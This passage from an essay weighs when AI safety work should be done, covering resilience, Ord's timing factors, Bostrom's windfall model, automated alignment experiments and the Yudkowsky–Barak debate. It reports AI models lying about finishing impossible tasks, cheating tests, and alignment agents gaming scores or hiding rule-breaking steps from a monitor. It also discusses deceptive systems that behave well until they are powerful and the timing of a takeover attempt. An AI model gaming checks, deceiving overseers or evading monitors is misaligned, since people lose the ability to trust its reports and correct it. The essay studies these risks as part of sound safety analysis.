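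Slow adoption also gives no protection against attackers, because a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. For misuse, they argue instead that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders made better use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

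### Uncertainty and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues a goal nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They explain the term with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurement settled the question. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. They think misalignment is more like the asteroid, and that governments should therefore make reducing the uncertainty a major policy aim by funding research on how attackers actually use AI, requiring companies to report failures, and protecting whistleblowers.

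They would reject the starting risk in Bostrom's model, because there is no set of similar past events, and no precise theory, from which to calculate it. They favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI proves correct. That is sensible where such policies exist, but a government deciding whether to permit a particular model has to act on some view of how dangerous it is, even if nobody puts a number on the risk. The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because astronomers could measure YR4's path years before it could arrive, and it is not clear that researchers will be able to measure the danger from AI that far ahead.

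They mainly recommend resilience rather than nonproliferation, which means trying to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave society relying on a few companies and a single line of defence, which one stolen model could break. They prefer defences closer to where the harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, but an email filter can still catch the fraud.

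Most of this work has to start early. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan call for AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. They therefore oppose deferring this work and complain that the American government has so far invested too little in it. They also admit that one of their proposals, encouraging companies to publish powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever existed.

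Correction works better in some industries than in others, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with two examples. When a driverless car hits someone, it is clear which company built it. Cruise, which put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But researchers still argue about which harms social media recommendation systems caused. A harm that nobody can trace to its cause may go uncorrected for years, even when it is large.

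In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with a third author in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but still think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. For example, if clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know how to make the trials faster. Alignment is one of several defences in their plan, and they think resilience is the one people neglect most.

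They have also become more interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly to get early warning if the result changes.

None of the three is an accelerationist. They write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time" to shape a technology's effects, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. Like Andreessen, they dislike broad restrictions on models, but they want errors corrected through regulation, public spending and institutional reform.

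### The doomed climber

If people learn from errors, and errors grow worse as AI grows more powerful, perhaps it is better for the errors to come early. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this idea to argue that safety measures can do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. She will break a few bones if she doesn't get it, but the chalk would let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her. A friend who knows this should refuse her the chalk.

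Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If people take safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure than if they do not.
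4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not take the safety measures. Hardly anyone believes this conclusion, but the reasoning looks sound, so the three philosophers present it as a puzzle, which they find difficult to escape.

The first premise is doubtful. If the chance of a failure in any year, given that none has happened yet, stays at 1%, the total chance reaches 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. But if it starts at 1% and safety work halves it every year, the total chance never exceeds 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. AI might help defenders as much as it adds to the danger, but the balance would fluctuate, and a single bad period could be enough to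 cause a failure.

These are good reasons to expect that safety work will never be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain. The argument can still hold if there is some doubt about whether failure will happen. Suppose the first failure would do 10 units of damage without safety measures and 100 with them. Measures with a 50% chance of preventing failure would raise the expected damage from 10 to 50. They would need a better than 90% chance of preventing it to be worth taking.

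The second premise no longer holds once a failure is as bad as it can be. A fall from 200 feet kills the climber as surely as a fall from 100. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI might do worse than kill everyone, and that if there is a maximum, their argument holds until AI can do that much harm. If AI is already powerful enough to cause human extinction, postponing the failure gives everyone more years of life without making anything worse.

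People can also take measures to reduce the damage a failure causes. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that such measures may spread out the timing of failures, which is dangerous if damage rises steeply over time. For example, if the damage equals the square of the year in which the failure happens, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 averages 125. If damage can never exceed 100 units, however, the same spread averages 62.5, so the measure helps.

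Whether the third premise holds depends on the safety measure. Making a model reliable enough to sell helps fund a more powerful one, while screening DNA orders does little to make AI more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary precautions like screening, or developing an antiviral against a known threat, provided they do not speed up AI development.

The comparison with the climber has a more important flaw when there can be several failures. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack much larger, since it now falls on the town, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They answer that AI disasters may be connected, so that an early one prompts better protection against the next. They also reply to the suggestion that people can learn over several climbs,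 arguing that chalk is a bad idea on each climb and therefore on all of them together. But the climber starts every climb from the ground, whereas after an AI accident the chips and the research remain and developers can continue from where they were. The early failure then protects people only if developers respond by stopping, slowing down or repairing the fault. Otherwise, withholding safety measures just adds a smaller disaster before the larger one.

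The fourth premise is less harmless than it sounds, because here it implies that researchers should let 10,000 people die in an accident they could have prevented, based on a forecast about a later accident. Many people would refuse to do that unless the forecast were extremely reliable. Cappelen and colleagues call rejecting the premise to escape their argument "a bit desperate".

Even if all four premises held, the conclusion would not favour accelerationists. It is compatible with restricting AI research, just as a friend who refuses the climber chalk can also tell her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible consequence.

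### Errors that leave nobody to learn

Arguments based on steam engines and aircraft use only examples of technologies that people managed to fix. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to list it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that errors can be corrected as they appear.

Luck has also played a part in catching errors in time. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that manufacturers of refrigerants and sprays happened to use chlorine compounds, which damaged the ozone layer slowly enough for scientists to work out the cause. Bromine is far more destructive to ozone, atom for atom. Crutzen thought that if manufacturers had used bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole might have opened worldwide in the 1970s, before chemists understood why. Even with chlorine, scientists predicted the damage from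 theory about a decade before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica.

A defender of trial and error can reply that survivorship bias hides only accidents that would have killed everyone. If new technologies often came close to doing that, history should contain several accidents that killed, say, a tenth of humanity, and it contains none. This is evidence about the technologies people have already built, but how far it applies to AI depends on how much AI resembles them, which is disputed.

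Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks. They say that destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones, and that institutions need time to deal with them. Supporters of resilience can accept much of this and treat it as a reason to rebuild the institutions. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and therefore wants countries to put resilience at the centre of their AI strategies. This kind of resilience is useful against any harm that institutions survive.

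Wildavsky's method of correcting errors as they appear can't help with a first error that kills everyone or permanently removes people's power to respond. It needs small trials whose failures resemble the large failure people want to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor believe AI development will include such trials, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

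That addresses the worry about clumsy systems, but a system that behaved well only until it had gained enough power would pass all of those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internal workings. But the methods for examining them would have to work before anyone gave a deceptive system real power, so even on their view researchers must finish some safety work in advance.

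## The view that safety work is better done later

People who agree that some safety work must come before AI systems gain real power can still think most of it should wait, because a year of research may achieve more later than now. This is a claim about safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of research lowers the risk. Many people who are very worried about AI accept some version of it.

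### Mars and the turbojet

An older argument for waiting was that the danger was too remote to work on. In 2015 Andrew Ng said that worrying about hostile AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet set foot. In 2023 Yann LeCun compared worrying about human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built one yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable.

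Ng's comparison now fits poorly, because some of the faults that worry safety researchers occur in commercial products. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. These faults are far from catastrophic, but researchers can already measure them and try to remove them.

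LeCun's comparison is stronger, since nobody can fully test a machine that does not exist. But Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran one in 1937, on a test bench where a failure would destroy little more than the engine. Engineers then had years to improve jets before many passengers depended on them. The example supports waiting to test an engine until it exists, but it gives no reason to expect that AI developers will have a similar interval before many people depend on their systems.

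### Ord's five factors

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more careful case for deferring some of the work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He described one factor that favours later work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters, and four that favour earlier work.

Nearsightedness favours waiting, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the main danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew what was needed.

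Course setting, which means checking whether people are heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, is more valuable the earlier it happens. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, fewer careers are wasted if it notices in its second year than in its tenth. Self-improvement is also more useful early. A degree at 22 is useful for a whole career, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits every year afterwards.

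Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. The last factor is serial depth, the number of steps that people must take one after another. Builders, for example, have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next, however many of them there are. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

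He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could have ten times as much. He therefore recommended focusing on preparation during the next decade and on direct research in the decades after that. He still wanted some early research, to find out whether the risk was real and to attract academics and donors.

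These were rough guesses based on the assumption that decades remained. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median forecast was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median was 2050. He inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His decade of preparation ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule, direct research should now be taking a larger share of the effort.

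A shorter timeline also changes how much each factor matters. Money invested at 3% above inflation doubles in about 23 years but grows by only 9% in three, and a student who begins a doctorate today may finish it too late. Nearsightedness matters less too, because researchers can predict a system two years away better than one 30 years away. Serial depth matters more, because a chain of steps that fits into 30 years may not fit into five.

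### How long is the chain?

If a research programme contains S years of steps that have to follow one another, and P researcher-years of work that n people can share, it takes at least

S + P/n years.

With S = 4 and P = 100, a team of 50 needs six years and a team of 1,000 needs just over four. No team, however large, can finish in less than four years. Someone who plans to defer alignment research and then hire heavily is therefore betting that S is small.

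*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether aligning superintelligence might need 10 to 30 years of serial research. It credits the idea to Nate Soares, who argued that some research needs one person to think deeply for a long time and fit many concepts together. The essay argues that even a 15% chance of needing such a long pause should stop a company from racing to build powerful AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, put the chance at about 5%, and later at 2% to 5%. But he said he might put a much higher probability on a related claim, that the problem takes years of serial research using models stronger than those available at the time. If that claim is true, much of the research cannot start until those models exist, and developers would then need to leave several years for it.

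These estimates are personal judgements, and nobody has a good way to measure S in advance. AI could shorten some steps by thinking faster than people, but it would help less with steps that require waiting for a long experiment or a government decision.

### The safety windfall

In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, safety improves at the same rate every year. In a later version, Bostrom assumes a "safety windfall", a burst of progress once the first full system exists and researchers can study it directly.

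Until then, in what he calls Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over, so progress is moderate. Phase 2 begins when developers have the system but are holding it back. In Phase 2a, which lasts weeks or months, researchers can work on the system's weights and raise its abilities slowly while watching for failures, and safety improves very fast. Progress stays fast for about another year in Phase 2b, though the easiest discoveries have already been made. In Phase 2c, it falls back to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years. After that, in Phase 2d, only slow, fundamental research is left.

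This shortens the best pause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk is 50% when the system first exists. Three months of Phase 2a cut it by 30%, to 35%, and a year of Phase 2b cuts that by 40%, to 21%. Each later year removes a tenth of the remaining risk. At that pace, with Bostrom's basic death rates, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches about 19%, so developers would launch after a little over two years. If the risk had fallen by a tenth a year from the start, they would have waited more than nine years.

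The windfall can even justify developing AI faster. In one of Bostrom's examples, the system would normally arrive in five years, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years away because an earlier arrival starts the period of fast safety progress sooner. This goes well beyond deferring safety work, and it relies on rates that Bostrom assumed. If a first look at the real system revealed that the whole approach was unsound, researchers would mostly learn that they had a serious problem, and fixing it might take many years.

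Bostrom also models safety tests, which developers repeat as they make the system safer. He assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. If its risk stayed at 20%, it would pass three tests in a row 51% of the time, while a system with a 10% risk would do so 73% of the time. As Bostrom accepts, such tests are better at exposing very dangerous systems than at telling a moderate risk from a smaller one. They would be even less useful against a system that recognised a test and behaved well until it ended.

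### AI researchers

Another reason to defer safety work is that AI may be able to do much of it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which developers first build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agents then help gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and each generation takes over more of the research. People hand over the main responsibility once AI outperforms them at every relevant task.

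The plan depends on each step being small. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, asked whether an AI with an IQ of 150 could help align one with an IQ of 155 in a way people could recognize as good, and whether the second AI could then do the same for one with an IQ of 160. IQ is a poor measure of AI. Even if each step worked, an error at one stage could carry over into the next.

AI already does a considerable share of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that the share was 1% in March. It also says that people and AI worked together on more than 90% of the research, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

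Most of this effort goes into capabilities. According to KSL, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. The company called these figures conservative because, when computing served both purposes equally, it counted that computing as capabilities work.

AI that speeds up all research also brings the deadline for safety work closer. Suppose a dangerous capability is six years away and the necessary safety work takes five. If AI doubles the speed of both, the capability arrives in three years and the safety work is ready in two and a half, still in time. But if two of the five years go to steps that AI cannot speed up, the safety work takes three and a half years and finishes six months late.

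A doubling is close to what the outside evaluator METR found when it studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the results, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR's best guess is that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these findings.

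### Experiments in automated alignment

Two experiments in 2026 tested AI on alignment research. The first, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), used a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more intelligent than themselves. The strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it can. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

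The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (scoring 0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, but the result suggests that the agents had partly exploited quirks of the small models they were given.

The second experiment covered ten faults, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each fault to five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved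 the model's score on a test the agents had not seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which they had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the AI. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing the result, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap to a perfect score and Claude's methods closed 85%. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

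Anthropic then came closer to the full plan by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's usual alignment training, closed 72%. This is the best evidence so far that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one. But the experiment covered only faults that researchers already know how to measure, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

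The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. People had written the benchmarks that supplied the scores, and 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used a single published technique. If researchers had put off all this work until AI could help, the agents would have had much less to build on.

### Checking the output

The agents sometimes cheated. In the first experiment, one noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In the second, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

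To limit cheating, a second copy of Opus 4.8 read each agent's code before it could run. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and could not change the paper afterwards. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. After the first experiment, Anthropic concluded that automated researchers need tests they cannot tamper with, and people to inspect their results and methods.

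Honest mistakes may be harder to catch than cheating. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. Raising a score on a deception test is a crisp task, but judging whether that score is evidence of how a far more capable system will behave is a fuzzy one. Human reviewers may get that judgment wrong in consistent ways, and an agent that learns from their approval would then learn to make the mistakes they miss.

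Combining the evidence is also difficult. If ten independent studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion, but if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Copies of the same AI are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand papers from them may provide much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. The monitor in the second experiment had the same weakness because it ran on the same model as the agents it checked.

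Bowkis and colleagues concede that people make such errors too, and that many of the AI errors seen so far are fairly easy to catch. Their claim that AI errors will become harder to find is therefore mainly a forecast. Still, a false belief that a powerful AI is safe could lead its developers to deploy it, whereas other sciences can often correct false beliefs through later experiments.

Supporters of automation can accept this and give AI only the tasks that people can check. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends giving AI problems with an easily verified numerical score. People would then have more time to decide what is worth measuring and whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

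### Endgame safety

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the researcher Steven Byrnes defines "endgame safety" as safety work that people do at the last moment, when they are already experimenting with AI that could get irreversibly out of control. He thinks some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can check the final program for bugs before it is written. But he rejects two arguments that people base on this.

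One view is that developers should reach the endgame quickly so that researchers can start on it. Suppose the endgame is ten years away and will last two years, which gives researchers twelve years. If developers bring it forward by five years, researchers have only seven, and the endgame still lasts two. Byrnes compares this to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for the five lost years.

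The other argument is that resources should move from today's researchers to their successors, who will know far more. Byrnes agrees that they will know more but expects them to be very short of time, because if they don't deploy their system soon, someone less careful probably will. Conceptual research may take years, and persuading other experts of its results may take years more. Even a researcher who can reproduce a fault at will may not know how to fix it, and a hurried repair could teach a deceptive system to hide better. If the solution is to start again with a different design, there may not be enough time.

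Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Byrnes had misrepresented his opponents. Shah did not know of anyone who seriously believed the crude argument for haste, and thought attacking it would mostly make readers who already agreed with Byrnes feel more certain. Byrnes maintained that some people did believe it, and pointed to another comment on the same page. But he revised the post to include a stronger version of the argument, and said he regretted the post's snarky tone.

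The stronger version of the argument holds that an endgame that starts earlier also lasts longer. If developers wait while computers improve, a new discovery might let AI advance very far almost at once, whereas starting now could spread the same progress over several years. In the example above, suppose an early endgame lasted six years instead of two, while the total time fell from twelve years to eleven. Researchers would still do better if a year of endgame work was worth much more than an ordinary year. Byrnes replied that this depends on guessing which obstacles developers will meet and in what order. He also doubted that computing power would be the limit on AI progress.

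Another commenter suggested a different reason for haste. With only three companies in the lead, one of them strongly focused on safety, perhaps a third of automated research would go to alignment. That share might fall to an eighth as more companies caught up. Judging by Anthropic's own figures of 6% and 12%, a third was probably too optimistic.

Byrnes argued that a project cannot suddenly recruit large numbers of good researchers. That argument has weakened since he made it because, according to KSL, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. His objections about conceptual research and persuasion are harder to answer with more labour, and the agents cannot yet take over fuzzy judgements.

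### What can wait

The case for waiting is strongest for work that needs the finished system and for clearly defined tasks that AI will soon do more cheaply. In the second experiment, an AI agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. Someone who spends this year tuning a small model by hand to improve its score on a sycophancy test may be doing work that an agent could do in an afternoon next year.

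The case for waiting is much weaker for conceptual research, because nobody knows how many of its steps must be done in sequence. Starting early loses some efficiency if the research turns out to be short, but if it takes ten years, hiring more people can't make up for a late start. Training researchers and agreeing on what would count as good evidence of safety also take years. Findings that could steer developers towards a safer design are most useful before companies have spent years on another one.

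People also have to develop new benchmarks and better ways of checking automated researchers' work early. The automated researchers need benchmarks to work toward, and if people leave them to develop the checks as well, people will have to trust the agents' conclusions about how far the agents can be trusted.

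## The view that safety must be solved before the capability exists

Deferring safety work is a reasonable gamble if people can try again after getting it wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody will get a second try with superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and knowledge, everyone on Earth will die.

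### The first-try argument

Part of their case is about how developers make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that nobody designs a model's behaviour piece by piece. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and developers don't know why the resulting system performs well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Early humans who enjoyed sugar found energy-rich food and were more likely to survive, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. Similarly, a model trained to win people's approval may end up with some other goal that happened to go along with approval in training, and pursue that goal once it has more power.

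That alone would be an ordinary fault, which developers could find and correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would not get the chance, for these reasons:

1. Some AI system will eventually be able to overpower humanity, and its situation will differ from that of every system researchers studied before it.
2. Researchers can't safely test their methods in that situation, so the methods have to work the first time they are needed.
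3. If the methods fail, nobody will be left who can correct the mistake.
4. Researchers must therefore finish the work before anyone builds such a system.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two situations "Before" and "After". Before, an AI can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing its goals. After, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. They illustrate the difference in online material for the book, which a reader quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. In their example, you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of the country, and you test him by making him pretend dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you have learned little about what he would do with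 an army.

Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it could already take over. But they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether it was fooled, and whether it would think the same way after becoming much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first real test of that theory would come when an AI could actually take over.

Proponents of this view accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try with something they can't fully test, such as a space probe, but only when they have strong theories of how it will behave. AI has no such theory yet. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible, and has written that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks humanity has both a deadline and only one try, and that either would be dangerous on its own.

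### Why an unknown date favours starting early

Nobody knows when such a system will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in *The Problem* (2024) that it will not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

Such a wide range of possible arrival dates is a reason to start safety work soon. Suppose the work takes five years. If the dangerous system is certain to arrive in 14 to 16 years, researchers can wait nine years before starting. But suppose 15 years is only the most likely arrival time, and there is a 10% chance that the system arrives within five years and a 25% chance that it arrives within ten. Then researchers who start today have a 10% chance of finishing too late, and those who wait five years have a 25% chance.

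Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argues this by analogy in *Human Compatible* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a defence, because nobody could know how long the work would take. He also imagines humanity sending an out-of-office reply to an email from a superior alien civilisation that says it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Russell answers Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars by comparing AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe there.

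In Russell's analogies, the asteroid and the aliens are definitely on their way, whereas many critics doubt that AI poses a comparable threat. The analogies are a good answer to people who accept the danger but think it is too early to work on it. They don't show that the danger is real, or that researchers can already tell which work will help.

Russell also points out that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts can also expect a technology too soon, as they have for decades with fusion power. But that error is less serious, because researchers who prepare for a system that arrives late may waste money and careers, whereas people may not survive to learn from the mistake of being unprepared for one that arrives early.

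Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company can therefore have good financial reasons for every step and no obvious place to stop. Yudkowsky warned in TIME in March 2023 that the critical thresholds might not be obvious and that nobody could calculate in advance when AI would reach them.

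### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. In their book, they propose putting advanced chips under international supervision, with limits low enough that nobody could legally keep nine of the best 2024 chips unmonitored. They would also outlaw research into more powerful AI techniques and, as a last resort, have governments destroy data centres that broke the rules.

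Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for one because the pause would end whether or not safety researchers had finished their work. A ban could last until they had finished.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, suggests that the United Kingdom should first prohibit development at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. Britain's AI Security Institute can't do this, according to the commentary, because it only conducts research and tests companies' models on a voluntary basis.

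Miotti's September 2026 article in TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A warning shot is an incident serious enough to alarm people but small enough for them to survive. A month earlier, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), which Miotti wrote with a colleague, described a recent warning that seemed to achieve little: OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its systems had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in the company's own framework. Soon afterwards the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments.

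A company can reorganise a team and still do the team's work, so this is only modest evidence that developers ignore warnings. A better reason not to wait is that a ban would take time. Even after an alarming accident, governments would have to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, and companies could continue training in the meantime. But governments might agree to such a drastic measure only after an accident.

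According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects to a ban on superintelligence by asking how anyone could prove it safe without first building it. He also fears that a ban would lead governments to create an official body to build it, which he calls the worst possible way to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares would point to the space probe, whose designers rely on theory for what they can't test. If no theory could ever be good enough, Ball's objection would be a reason for a cautious government to make the ban permanent. A permanent ban would be a much greater sacrifice than a temporary one, especially for the people Bostrom has in mind, who will die anyway without superintelligence.

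### How sharp is the line?

Barak thinks Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line between Before and After. He expects a long series of models, each a little more capable than the last and given more responsibility. His version of the story has many Bobs. The early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and eventually one becomes a real mayor. All the earlier Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly, despite being imperfect at everything else, for the first sign of trouble to come when a Bob is already dictator of the world. Barak expects them to fail at this, and he expects increasingly large accidents long before AI could kill everyone.

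Barak also finds "taking over" too vague to mark a boundary, because an AI might gain control of a company, or of a small country with nuclear weapons, without controlling the world. Even if AI systems started building their own successors, he thinks the change would take time. Suppose one model takes eight months to train and each successor takes half as long as the one before. All the successors together would still take another eight months. That might be long enough for a prepared company to react, but probably not for a government that hadn't yet written a law.

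Yudkowsky answered that gradual progress does not remove the problem, because methods that researchers develop while they can survive failures must still work when a failure would kill them. Even if progress is gradual, the first fatal failure can come suddenly. Barak expects obvious warning signs before then.

A reader of Barak's essay used a simple model to show how gradual progress could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it thinks the chance has reached 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and attacks on the 23rd. If its developers could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would attack on day 18, with an 18% chance of success. They would probably catch it, but they would have taken a serious risk to get that warning.

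Barak objected that this treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. With many copies from several companies, some would probably act too early. If 100 copies each had an independent 2% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. But copies of the same model are unlikely to err independently, so the real chance could be much lower.

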